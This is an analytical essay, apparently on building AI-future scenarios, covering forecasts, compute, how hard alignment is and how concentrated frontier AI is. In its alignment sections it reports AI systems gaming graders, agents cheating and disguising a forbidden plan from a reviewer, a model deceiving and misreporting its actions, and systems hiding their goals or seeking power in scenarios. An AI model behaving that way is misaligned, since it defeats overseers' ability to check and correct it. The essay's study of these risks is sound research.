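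Some users of the scenarios have dropped this axis. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted them, it treated high capability as a baseline assumption and kept only the three scenarios in the middle and fast trajectories. It reasoned that the important question for health care is how the system deploys advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. This lets the department focus on other uncertainties, but it also means the department does not test its plans against a slowdown.

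Scenario builders can limit the drift by writing endpoints as absolute levels with a date and a success rate, and by recording what AI could do at the time. An endpoint such as "completes 40-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by December 2030" may prove too easy, but it is specific enough for readers to tell.

### Current timeline forecasts

Published forecasts of advanced AI now range from 2028 to the next century. Much of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different milestones.

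The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has forecasts at the early end of the range. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives median dates for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032.

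Kokotajlo and Lifland now assume a faster doubling time. Kokotajlo's forecast also changed because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and he lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at the doubling rate he assumes. Researchers can measure a model's time horizon, but how long it must be before a company could do without its engineers is still a matter of judgement.

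At the late end, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance, which implies only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median would be later. The report uses a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

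*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, fall between the two ends of the range of forecasts.

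| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, which must pass tests that include robotics | October 2032 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
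| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The forecasts of 2028 and 2050 do not strictly contradict each other, because an automated coder could exist decades before AI outperforms lawyers, managers and doctors. But differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training in the same organisation reach very different conclusions from the same data.

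Sarma and colleagues also find that forecasts have moved earlier across several methods, which they take as a meaningful signal. But the Metaculus forecast, which MacAskill and Moorhouse record as mid-2030 in February 2025, had moved more than two years later by July 2026. The spread of forecasts is a good reason for scenario builders to keep arrival dates as an axis. A set of scenarios that all begin with human-level AI in 2029 would be of little use to a planner who finds the expert panel more convincing.

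### Capability and economic change

A common objection to the pace axis is that capability measures do not track economic change. The software horizon grew 180-fold in under two years, and nothing in the economy grew nearly as fast.

METR largely agrees that its time horizons do not measure how much of a job AI can do. Its human completion times are closer to those of someone new to a project, who would need far longer for many tasks than a professional who already knows it. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks also come mostly from software-related fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that cannot be scored automatically. When METR judged AI work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

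Ordinary users may not notice gains on hard tests either. On a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, GPT-5 scored 99.6 per cent and its predecessor GPT-4o scored 42 per cent, yet users who compared the two models' answers did not prefer GPT-5. Some experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted thought many people do not ask questions hard enough to reveal the difference. Users also found GPT-5 colder, which may have affected their preference.

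The 2023 survey supports the objection less than it seems to. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap between its two medians partly to deployment, since full automation of labour requires businesses to use capable AI. But respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both questions. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the two dates should be close. The gap mostly shows how strongly question wording affects answers.

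There is also evidence that capability has begun to affect spending. Kokotajlo notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, nine months after its release. Revenue shows that customers find the product worth paying for, but it does not measure how much more they produce with it.

The objection is valid against anyone who reads a time horizon as a forecast of growth or unemployment. A labour ministry needs a separate axis for adoption, because employers can be slow to use even very capable systems. The objection is much weaker where a few users are enough to cause the change. An AI developer can use its own systems to speed up research before it sells them to anyone, and an attacker needs only one capable system to break into a network. In these cases, anyone who waited for economic statistics would notice the change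 too late.

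## Technical paradigm and computing power

Most scenario sets vary how fast AI improves without treating the causes as separate axes. The Centre for Future Generations considered parameters for the supply of training data, the supply of chips and a Chinese move against Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. It left out all three because it saw them as causes of other parameters, such as whether AI systems automate research.

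Leaving out the causes is reasonable for many users. A health ministry planning for AI that can do a month of skilled work gains little from knowing whether more chips or better algorithms produced it. But the cause also affects how much AI costs, how many developers can build it, and whether progress could suddenly stop or restart, so two scenarios with the same capability score can differ on all three.

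### What could hold progress back

Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, a market commentary that relays figures from the research institute Epoch AI, splits the growth since 2018 into three factors. Each year, developers use about 1.7 times as many chips as the year before, train for about 1.5 times as long, and have chips about 1.4 times as fast. Together, these factors multiply compute by about 3.6 a year, which leaves part of the growth unexplained. Training time is the factor most likely to stop growing, since a three-month run that lengthened by half every year would take almost two years after five years. Without longer runs, the other two factors would multiply compute by only about 2.4 a year.

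Money could also run short. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), five large US technology companies made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. At four of the five, this spending now exceeds the cash their operations bring in, so they depend on lenders and shareholders. AI revenue is growing faster than investment, which makes a collapse in funding less likely. Still, OpenAI's latest funding round raised only $11 billion of the $30 billion it had hoped for.

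Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed somewhat. Luke Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the chips' total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. But quarterly sales of capacity have grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity should fall towards 2.5 times a year. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. The supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limits how fast factories can expand, and a war over Taiwan could cut chip supply much more abruptly. Epoch AI research that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief* finds China more exposed to such disruption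 than the United States.

Electricity limits where developers can put their chips and how soon they can switch them on. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) reports, citing the consulting firm McKinsey, that more than 2,500 gigawatts of energy projects worldwide are waiting for grid connections, and that by 2030 AI data centres in the United States will use as much electricity as California does today. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. The amount of computing that leading AI supercomputers do per unit of energy grows by about 34% a year. If that growth continued, and AI's share of data-centre electricity rose fivefold, the projected electricity would support about 65 times as much AI computing in 2030 as in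 2024. Six years of growth at 2.6 times a year would require about 300 times as much, so either electricity will slow the growth before 2030 or the agency's projection was too low.

A shortage of data could limit AI progress. The training datasets of leading language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, and the Government Office for Science warns that public text written by people may run out before 2030. The Centre for Future Generations would count this "data wall" as breached if developers increased the amount of useful, high-quality text at least fivefold, for instance by having AI write it. If datasets kept growing at the same rate, a fivefold increase would last about 19 months.

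Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which needs less human-written text but requires good tasks and reliable graders. Graders are programs that check a model's answers. In Plateau, the slowest of CFG's five scenarios, every field needs its own grader, and AI systems often learn to trick the grader instead of mastering the task. The systems become very good at narrow tasks but remain poor at everything else.

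Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. The Centre for Future Generations estimates this gain at about threefold a year, or 12 to 15 times a year when multiplied by the growth in training compute. The price of using AI has fallen even faster. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper article about an Epoch AI report, compares two models that both score 75 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and about 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

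Such drops may not last. Across five tests, the price of a fixed level of performance at first fell by 66 per cent a quarter, but after two years it was falling by 32 per cent. Sustained for a year, the first rate would cut the price 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. Algorithmic progress could slow further if the easy savings run out or if researchers lack the compute to test new ideas.

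Running a trained model, which AI companies call inference, also takes compute. Models that reason for longer before answering use more of it, as do agents that work for hours. For agents, memory can matter more than raw speed, because they have to keep a long record of their work at hand. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate comes from a model of how chips should perform. In a check with one AI model, Nvidia's GB300 chip handled only about half the predicted work, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because the GB300 was eight times better at this work than the older H200, but its successor should be only about 2.2 times better than the GB300.

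A shortage of inference compute would limit how many copies of an AI system people can run, even if each copy is very capable. In the UK scenario "Augmented Growth", such a shortage is one reason people stay involved in most tasks. It could also slow a takeoff, because a developer that automates its research needs chips to run all its artificial researchers.

### Whether scaling current methods is enough

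People who expect more of the same inputs to produce far more capable AI usually point to scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve as developers add compute, data and size. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + aC^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $C$ is training compute, and $L_{\infty}$ is the error that no amount of compute removes. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by about 11 per cent. Gains therefore continue, but each one costs more than the last. The formula also does not say which abilities a lower error will bring, and it describes past experiments, so it could stop holding.

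Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies think scaling will continue to work, in which case superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. Recent results give them some support. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on an index that combines many tests, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

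Sceptics think current AI systems lack abilities that scaling will not provide. The Government Office for Science points out that these systems cannot easily keep learning from experience. They can use what fits into their working memory, or their developers can retrain them, but retraining can make them lose earlier skills. They also struggle to produce original insights and to do work that cannot be checked automatically. If overcoming these limits requires a new architecture, human-level AI could arrive much later than 2030. A high score on an index of tests does not show that the limits have been overcome, since tests favour work that is easy to grade.

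It is also hard to say what counts as a new approach. The Government Office for Science describes reasoning models as a new paradigm, but developers built them on the existing architecture and improved them with more compute. Someone could therefore attribute the progress from 2022 to 2026 to scaling alone or to a breakthrough. An axis needs a narrower question, such as whether the leading systems in December 2030 can retain skills they learn in their daily work without retraining.

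If scaling is enough, frontier AI will remain expensive. The largest training runs are likely to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Segal thinks countries other than the United States and China may never catch up if costs stay this high and AI also speeds up its own development. Developers would mostly need to protect their trained models, because the general method is already widely known. Competitors and governments could often spot a new rival early, because huge data centres are hard to hide.

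If progress requires a new idea, a small team might find it, and outsiders might not know until the system worked. However, ideas can spread quickly. In "Decentralised mayhem", one of the two endings of Plateau, rivals hire researchers away from the company behind a breakthrough, and an open-weight developer matches it within four months. The number of developers at the frontier could fall to one and then rise again. If the new method also needs enormous amounts of compute, fewer would stay there, because the companies with the most chips would soon regain their advantage.

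### CFG's compute projections

For each of its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations estimated the compute used in the largest training run completed each year. Each scenario has a starting growth rate and a factor that slows growth over time, as developers run into limits on electricity, chips, data and how fast distant chips can exchange signals. The last column of the table shows the result of five years of growth without any slowing.

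| Scenario | What happens | Starting growth per year | Slowing factor | Growth over five years, unslowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI runs into technical limits | 2.5 times | 0.7 | 98 times |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | 3 times | 0.8 | 243 times |
| Diplomacy | A major incident interrupts progress | 3.25 times | 0.85 | 363 times |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete | 3.25 times | 0.875 | 363 times |
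| Take-off | AI research accelerates itself | 3.5 times | 0.9 | 525 times |

The two extremes come from

$$2.5^5 \approx 98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3.5^5 \approx 525$$

so the largest run in Take-off would be 5.4 times the size of the largest run in Plateau. Starting from $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024, Take-off would reach $2.4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2029. That is more than twice what Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030, so some slowing is necessary. Slowing also widens the gap between the scenarios. For illustration, suppose the factor applies each year to the part of the growth rate above 1, so that 2.5 becomes 2.05 in the second year. Five years would then give about 18 times in Plateau and 256 times in Take-off, a 14-fold difference.

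The disagreement about algorithms is larger still. Estimates of how much less compute developers need each year for the same result range from about 3 times to about 60 times. The high figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). After one year, the high and low estimates differ by a factor of 20, which is more than the gap in compute after five years.

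The estimates do not all measure the same thing. Scher's measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. Progress at the frontier may be much slower, so it would make little sense to compound a 60-fold annual gain over five years. But a much smaller disagreement still matters. If algorithms improve by a factor of 4.2 a year instead of 3, the difference after five years is as large as the whole unslowed gap between Plateau and Take-off.

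Compute is a poor choice for the main difference between slow and fast futures. Even in Take-off, compute at first grows more slowly than the four- to fivefold a year seen since 2010, yet AI improves faster than ever. The scenarios differ in how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. For example, both endings of Plateau begin with the same giant training run, but it brings only modest gains and investors flee in one ending, while it produces a reliable agent in the other.

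The Centre for Future Generations also derived its compute figures from the stories in its scenarios, so events in a story sometimes determine how much compute there is. In one ending of Take-off, for example, compute growth speeds up in 2031 because AI systems are trying to gain power.

Compute is still worth tracking. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress too. Compute is also easier to measure than ideas, and governments can restrict it. A trade ministry deciding on export controls might reasonably make compute an axis. For most other users, the more useful axis is whether ten times the compute still produces a large gain in what AI can do.

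### Chip wars and failed scaling

The Government Office for Science gives its "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" scenarios the lowest score for capability. It describes the AI of 2030 in almost the same words in both, and progress slows after 2028 in each. In Slow Burn, the causes are limited compute, weaknesses in current architectures and a lack of good data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves developers short of chips.

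In a chip war, existing methods still work, but developers cannot get enough hardware to scale them up. Chips already in data centres become more valuable, which favours the United States, where 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone since 2022. Businesses look for models that need less compute, and in Open Frontier this pushes them towards open-weight systems, including many from China. Progress could pick up once factories and shipping recover, and governments would probably expect that. They could prepare by stockpiling chips, building factories at home or deciding in advance which services get scarce compute first.

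If scaling fails, buying more chips does little to improve the best models. Data centres may have spare capacity, and running existing AI could become very cheap. Stockpiling chips or building new factories would not restart progress, so a government would do better to fund research into other approaches. The timing of a breakthrough would be hard to predict. Its effects could be sudden, because developers could immediately apply the new method to a huge stock of existing chips.

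Slow Burn is an imperfect example of failed scaling because compute is also short there. Plateau is closer because its AI stops improving much despite massive increases in computing power, although investors also withdraw. A chip war can also happen in a fast future. In "Hot War", one ending of CFG's Arms Race scenario, China invades Taiwan after a state-backed training run has already produced a leap in automated research. Scenario builders can keep a single pace axis and still separate these cases by splitting its low end into two versions, one where developers lack chips and one where they lack ideas.

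## How difficult alignment turns out to be

The pace axis describes how capable AI will be, and a separate axis describes how hard it will be to make AI do what its developers intend. Nobody knows how hard that will be for systems far more capable than today's. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats the difficulty as uncertain, ranging from very easy to impossible, and the company prefers to prepare for the whole range rather than bet on one part of it.

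On this view, alignment difficulty is a fact about the world that planners have yet to learn. Governments and companies can decide how much alignment research to fund, but not how much a given kind of system needs. They have some choice over which kind of system to build, however, and this can affect the difficulty. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to one of the scales below, lists the architecture of AI systems as one of the factors that determine it.

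### Three scales of difficulty

Anthropic divides the possible difficulty of alignment into three cases. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible, but a large and focused research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, people cannot control a system broadly more intelligent than they are, so nobody should build one.

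Samuel Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) uses a finer scale. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Later techniques generally build on earlier ones.

| Level | What is enough | What the world is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without clearly bad goals | Even superhuman systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
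| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer | Careful feedback in many situations covers the unusual cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which an AI model supplies extra feedback | Human feedback alone is too sparse and unclear |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided | Systems learn to deceive human judges, but better-than-human feedback prevents it |
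| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants help to improve | People need AI's help to find good enough methods of oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings | Even perfect feedback on behaviour leaves some deception in place |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems in containment | Systems defeat these tools too, but people can still contain and study them |
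| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Failures come too fast, or only after deployment, so experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that does not use deep learning, the basis of current systems | No change to deep learning makes it safe |
| 10 | Nothing | Aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle |

The scale has two main breaks. After level 3, good behaviour in front of human judges no longer shows that a system has the intended goals. After level 7, systems suddenly become so capable that earlier techniques stop working. Martin also warns that the levels are only ranked, and the last few steps may be much larger than the first. Averaging experts' answers would therefore be a mistake. If half a panel chose level 2 and half chose level 8, the average would be level 5, which none of them expects.

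The Centre for Future Generations uses a yes-or-no parameter, "scalable alignment", which is "yes" if someone knows a method that still works when humans can no longer judge the systems' work. This measures what people know, not how hard the problem is. A very hard problem counts as "yes" once researchers have solved it, while an easy one could count as "no" if current methods would work on superhuman systems but nobody has established that they do. A "yes" also doesn't mean that every developer uses the method, since one in a hurry might skip it.

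The Centre also sets a higher standard than some researchers think necessary. Martin cites the view of Jan Leike and colleagues that no known method works at every level of intelligence, but that developers may only need to align a system good enough to take over alignment research. A world where they had done so could still count as a "no" on the Centre's parameter, although its prospects would be much better than those of a world with no usable method.

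### Difficulty, effort and visibility

An alignment axis often combines how hard the problem is, how much effort people put into it, and whether they can see failures in time to respond. The Government Office for Science's "Security" axis combines them because it scores the outcome in 2030. The scenario "Augmented Growth" gets the top score, 5, after dangerous incidents drove major progress on technical safety. "Slow Burn" gets 4, although investment cuts held back safety research. A research ministry can't tell from these scores whether more funding would have helped. More funding evidently did help in Augmented Growth, but in Slow Burn less capable AI and good cyber defences kept most harm in check without it.

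The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that investment in AI capabilities may be more than 100 times investment in alignment research. That ratio may be harmless if alignment is easy, but it could determine the outcome if alignment is moderately hard. At level 10, no amount of alignment research would be enough.

Visibility matters because developers can only fix failures they notice. In "Take-Off", incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work, while the leading AI system hides its goals. A planner in that world would see much the same evidence as one in a safe world. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic cases might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

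Difficulty and visibility are related, since verifying alignment gets harder further up Martin's scale, but a difficult problem can still be visible. At level 7, AI systems routinely defeat oversight, yet researchers can catch them doing so in containment and learn from it. At level 8, researchers no longer get that chance. A government that expects level 7 should fund secure laboratories, whereas one that expects level 8 has good reason to stop development before anyone builds the system.

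### Loss of control and misuse on one axis

The UK axis covers misuse as well as alignment, control and interpretability. The scenarios Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4 on it, for different reasons. In Slow Burn, AI agents still delete emails by mistake and attackers still trick them, though the damage is limited. In Transformation Economy, AI generally does what its operators intend, but open-weight models still substantially help people who want to cause harm.

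Very different futures can get the same score on this axis. Each of the two invented futures below does well on one half of the axis and badly on the other, so a workshop that weighted the halves equally would give both a 3.

| | Obedient AI, widespread misuse | Well-guarded AI, hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
| **What goes well** | AI does what its users want, and developers can explain its reasoning | Developers block nearly all misuse |
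| **What goes wrong** | Criminals and hostile states use powerful open-weight models for attacks | The leading system conceals its goals and resists control |
| **Access to model weights** | Restrict it, because users can strip out safeguards | Widen it to independent researchers, who can look for deception |
| **AI in cyber defence** | Use much more of it, to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do | Remove the suspect system from critical networks |

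The policies in the last two rows are opposites. A security ministry that knew only the score could easily choose the wrong one, for example by giving the most dangerous system more control of its networks.

The Centre for Future Generations avoids this by treating guardrails against misuse as a separate parameter. It counts them as sufficient if they prevent misuse that causes more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, or that shifts an election result by more than 3 per cent. The separation is worthwhile even in a scenario set with only a few axes. Martin points out that misuse becomes a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is, so easy alignment is a poor reason to assume that AI is safe in a scenario.

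### Why difficulty may rise with capability

A single value for alignment difficulty also assumes that the same techniques work throughout a scenario. In 2023, Martin thought GPT-4 needed techniques between levels 2 and 3, which was roughly what developers were using. He suggested that its successor might need level 5.

Suppose that the best AI of 2027 needs level 3 and developers have mastered level 4. By 2030, the best AI needs level 6 and developers have reached level 5. Alignment research has advanced, but the best AI is no longer safe. Neither "easy" nor "hard" describes alignment in this scenario. The Government Office for Science expects safety measures to lag behind capability, especially when capability improves quickly.

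A model can behave better and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a: Alignment Assessment*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests), says that Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned so far but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The model acted on bad intentions less often, but it could do more harm when it did. If misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer but each instance does a hundred times more damage, the expected damage rises tenfold.

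Alignment may be harder for groups of AI agents than for single agents. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of agents working towards a common goal found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents. A model that a developer finds safe when tested alone could therefore still cause trouble when thousands of copies work together.

Greater capability could also make alignment easier. More capable systems may better understand what people mean, and they can help with alignment research. Alignment could get easier for a while as capability grows, then suddenly much harder once people can no longer check the systems' work.

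Scenario builders can allow for this by replacing the single value with a limit, the most capable kind of AI that known methods can align by a given date. One scenario might say that in 2030 the methods work on AI that does month-long tasks but fail on AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. Comparing this limit with the capability axis shows whether the scenario's AI has already passed the limit or is still approaching it. The Canadian set partly does this by varying control only for superintelligence.

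### Evidence from 2026

The most encouraging result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated alignment researchers. These are AI agents that read the literature, propose a training method, try it and learn from the score. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests. They trained small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt took about half an hour on one chip.

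For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests, so a method scored zero if it left even one test unimproved. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

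The result is good evidence that developers can quickly reduce failures they know how to measure. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ones on all seven failures where the two could be compared. The setup favoured the agents, which made about 150 scored attempts per failure, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a developer could buy far more of this kind of research than before.

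The result is much weaker evidence about the upper levels of Martin's scale, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise, so even this success depended on having several good tests. If a failure were too new or too rare to have a test, the agents would have nothing to optimise for. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

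Closing most of a gap can also leave many failures. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average. At that rate, a model that had passed 40 per cent of its tests beforehand would pass 91 per cent and still fail about one in eleven. That failure rate may be acceptable in a chatbot, but not in a system that runs a power grid.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is closer to what developers would need for each generation of AI to align the next. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index, and people could still judge the behaviour being tested.

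Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) bears more directly on the middle of the scale. In that project, Claude looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, just as people may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. Anthropic says its agents outperformed human researchers. However, the experimenters could measure success, which people supervising superhuman AI might not be able to do.

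The automated researchers also provided some evidence on visibility. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The agents mostly resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The Government Office for Science says that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what happens inside it. If models stop revealing their plans, the same checks could detect less cheating even as it becomes more common.

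Developers' own risk ratings are less informative about how difficult alignment is, partly because developers sell the models they rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and notes that the company had rated the alignment risk from its more capable Fable 5 as very low. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same rating but considered the risk higher than for models before Mythos Preview. A model can get a low rating because it has good goals or because it is not capable enough to do much harm undetected. In the second case, the rating could rise quickly with the next model.

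By contrast, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that alignment is difficult. The company cancelled the model's planned October release after internal tests. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

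This shows that alignment does not automatically improve from one model to the next. OpenAI had been trying to stop its models from giving up on tasks too early, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. An agent trained to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. If that is the cause, which OpenAI is still investigating, it would be a fairly ordinary engineering problem. The tests also caught the problem before release. The case fits an intermediate world better than an easy one, but it does not rule out a much harder one, because the tests could not have revealed a model that behaved well only while it was being tested.

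### Routine engineering or failure by default

People who expect alignment to be routine engineering see in these results a familiar cycle in which a model misbehaves, researchers build a test for the problem, and the next round of training reduces it. They expect this to keep working because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so may already contain a good model of what people want, which training only has to bring out. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks developers can manage if they only have to train away behavioural problems that are easy to detect, though he accepts that they could still fail.

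People who expect failure by default doubt that the serious problems will be easy to detect. Martin bases the first break in his scale on an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She argues that because human judges make mistakes, a system that understands its situation can earn more reward by predicting what they will approve of than by doing what they actually want. Training then favours a system that looks perfect whenever people can check it, and more of the same training will not reveal the difference.

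The disagreement is partly about what training teaches. Martin notes that systems may have a natural bias towards simple, honest strategies, even when deceiving the judges would earn slightly more reward. RLHF could be enough if that bias is strong, but if reward matters more, the system will learn to exploit its judges' mistakes. Current tests cannot settle this for superhuman systems, because in either case a system would be expected to behave well where the judges are reliable.

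Martin bases the second break on a more pessimistic argument by Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI. Soares expects AI systems at some point to gain general intelligence so quickly that the methods that had kept them aligned stop working. Success with weaker systems would then be little evidence of success with stronger ones. The steady growth of METR's time horizons is some reason to doubt such a jump, but the length of tasks a system can complete could grow smoothly even if the way it pursues its goals changed suddenly.

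The two views also have opposite implications for work on RLHF. If RLHF is enough, improving it makes AI safer, but if it is not, improving it makes AI more useful while hiding the remaining problems, which encourages companies to deploy systems they should not trust. In 2023, Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by assuming that the world may be in a pessimistic case until there is sufficient evidence otherwise. Scenario builders can apply the same caution by including at least one future in which AI passes every available test but is still misaligned.

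## Concentration of frontier AI and openness of models

How much harm misaligned or misused AI can do depends partly on who has it. Many scenario sets cover this with a single axis that combines how many actors can build frontier AI with how many people can use or copy what they build. But these can vary separately, since one company could build the best model and publish its weights, or ten companies could each keep their weights secret.

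Concentration refers to how few actors can build frontier AI. Development is unipolar if one actor leads decisively and multipolar if several are comparable. The distinction goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. The outcome would be unipolar if the project used that lead to put a single decision-making body in charge, and multipolar if several powers still competed after superintelligence arrived.

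Bostrom used "unipolar" and "multipolar" to describe who ends up with power, but scenario builders often use them to describe who is ahead in development. A developer could be a year ahead in 2028 and still not dominate anyone, because its government controls it or its rivals have nuclear weapons. Scenario builders who label a scenario "unipolar" should therefore specify whether one actor has a lead or controls the world.

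### Measures of concentration

Scenario builders can measure concentration by the number of frontier developers, how many months ahead the leader is, or each actor's share of computing power.

The number of frontier developers depends on how the frontier is defined. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation, so a strict count might give three. Counting every developer within six months of the leader would add at least Amazon and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Neither count shows whether the developers are equally strong.

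Competition economists deal with unequal sizes by calculating an effective number of competitors from their shares $s_i$:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Five equal competitors give 5, and the result falls towards 1 as one of them pulls away. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much AI computing linked chips can do, and China had 15 per cent. Treating everyone else as a single country gives

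$$N = \frac{1}{0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 1.7$$

By this measure, AI computing is somewhat more concentrated than it would be if two equal powers shared all of it.

The American lead looks smaller when measured in months than in computing power. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same score on a general index as an American model released 93 days earlier. China was therefore about three months behind, with roughly a fifth of the American computing power. Matching an existing result takes less compute than reaching it first, so a follower can stay close for a long time without being able to overtake.

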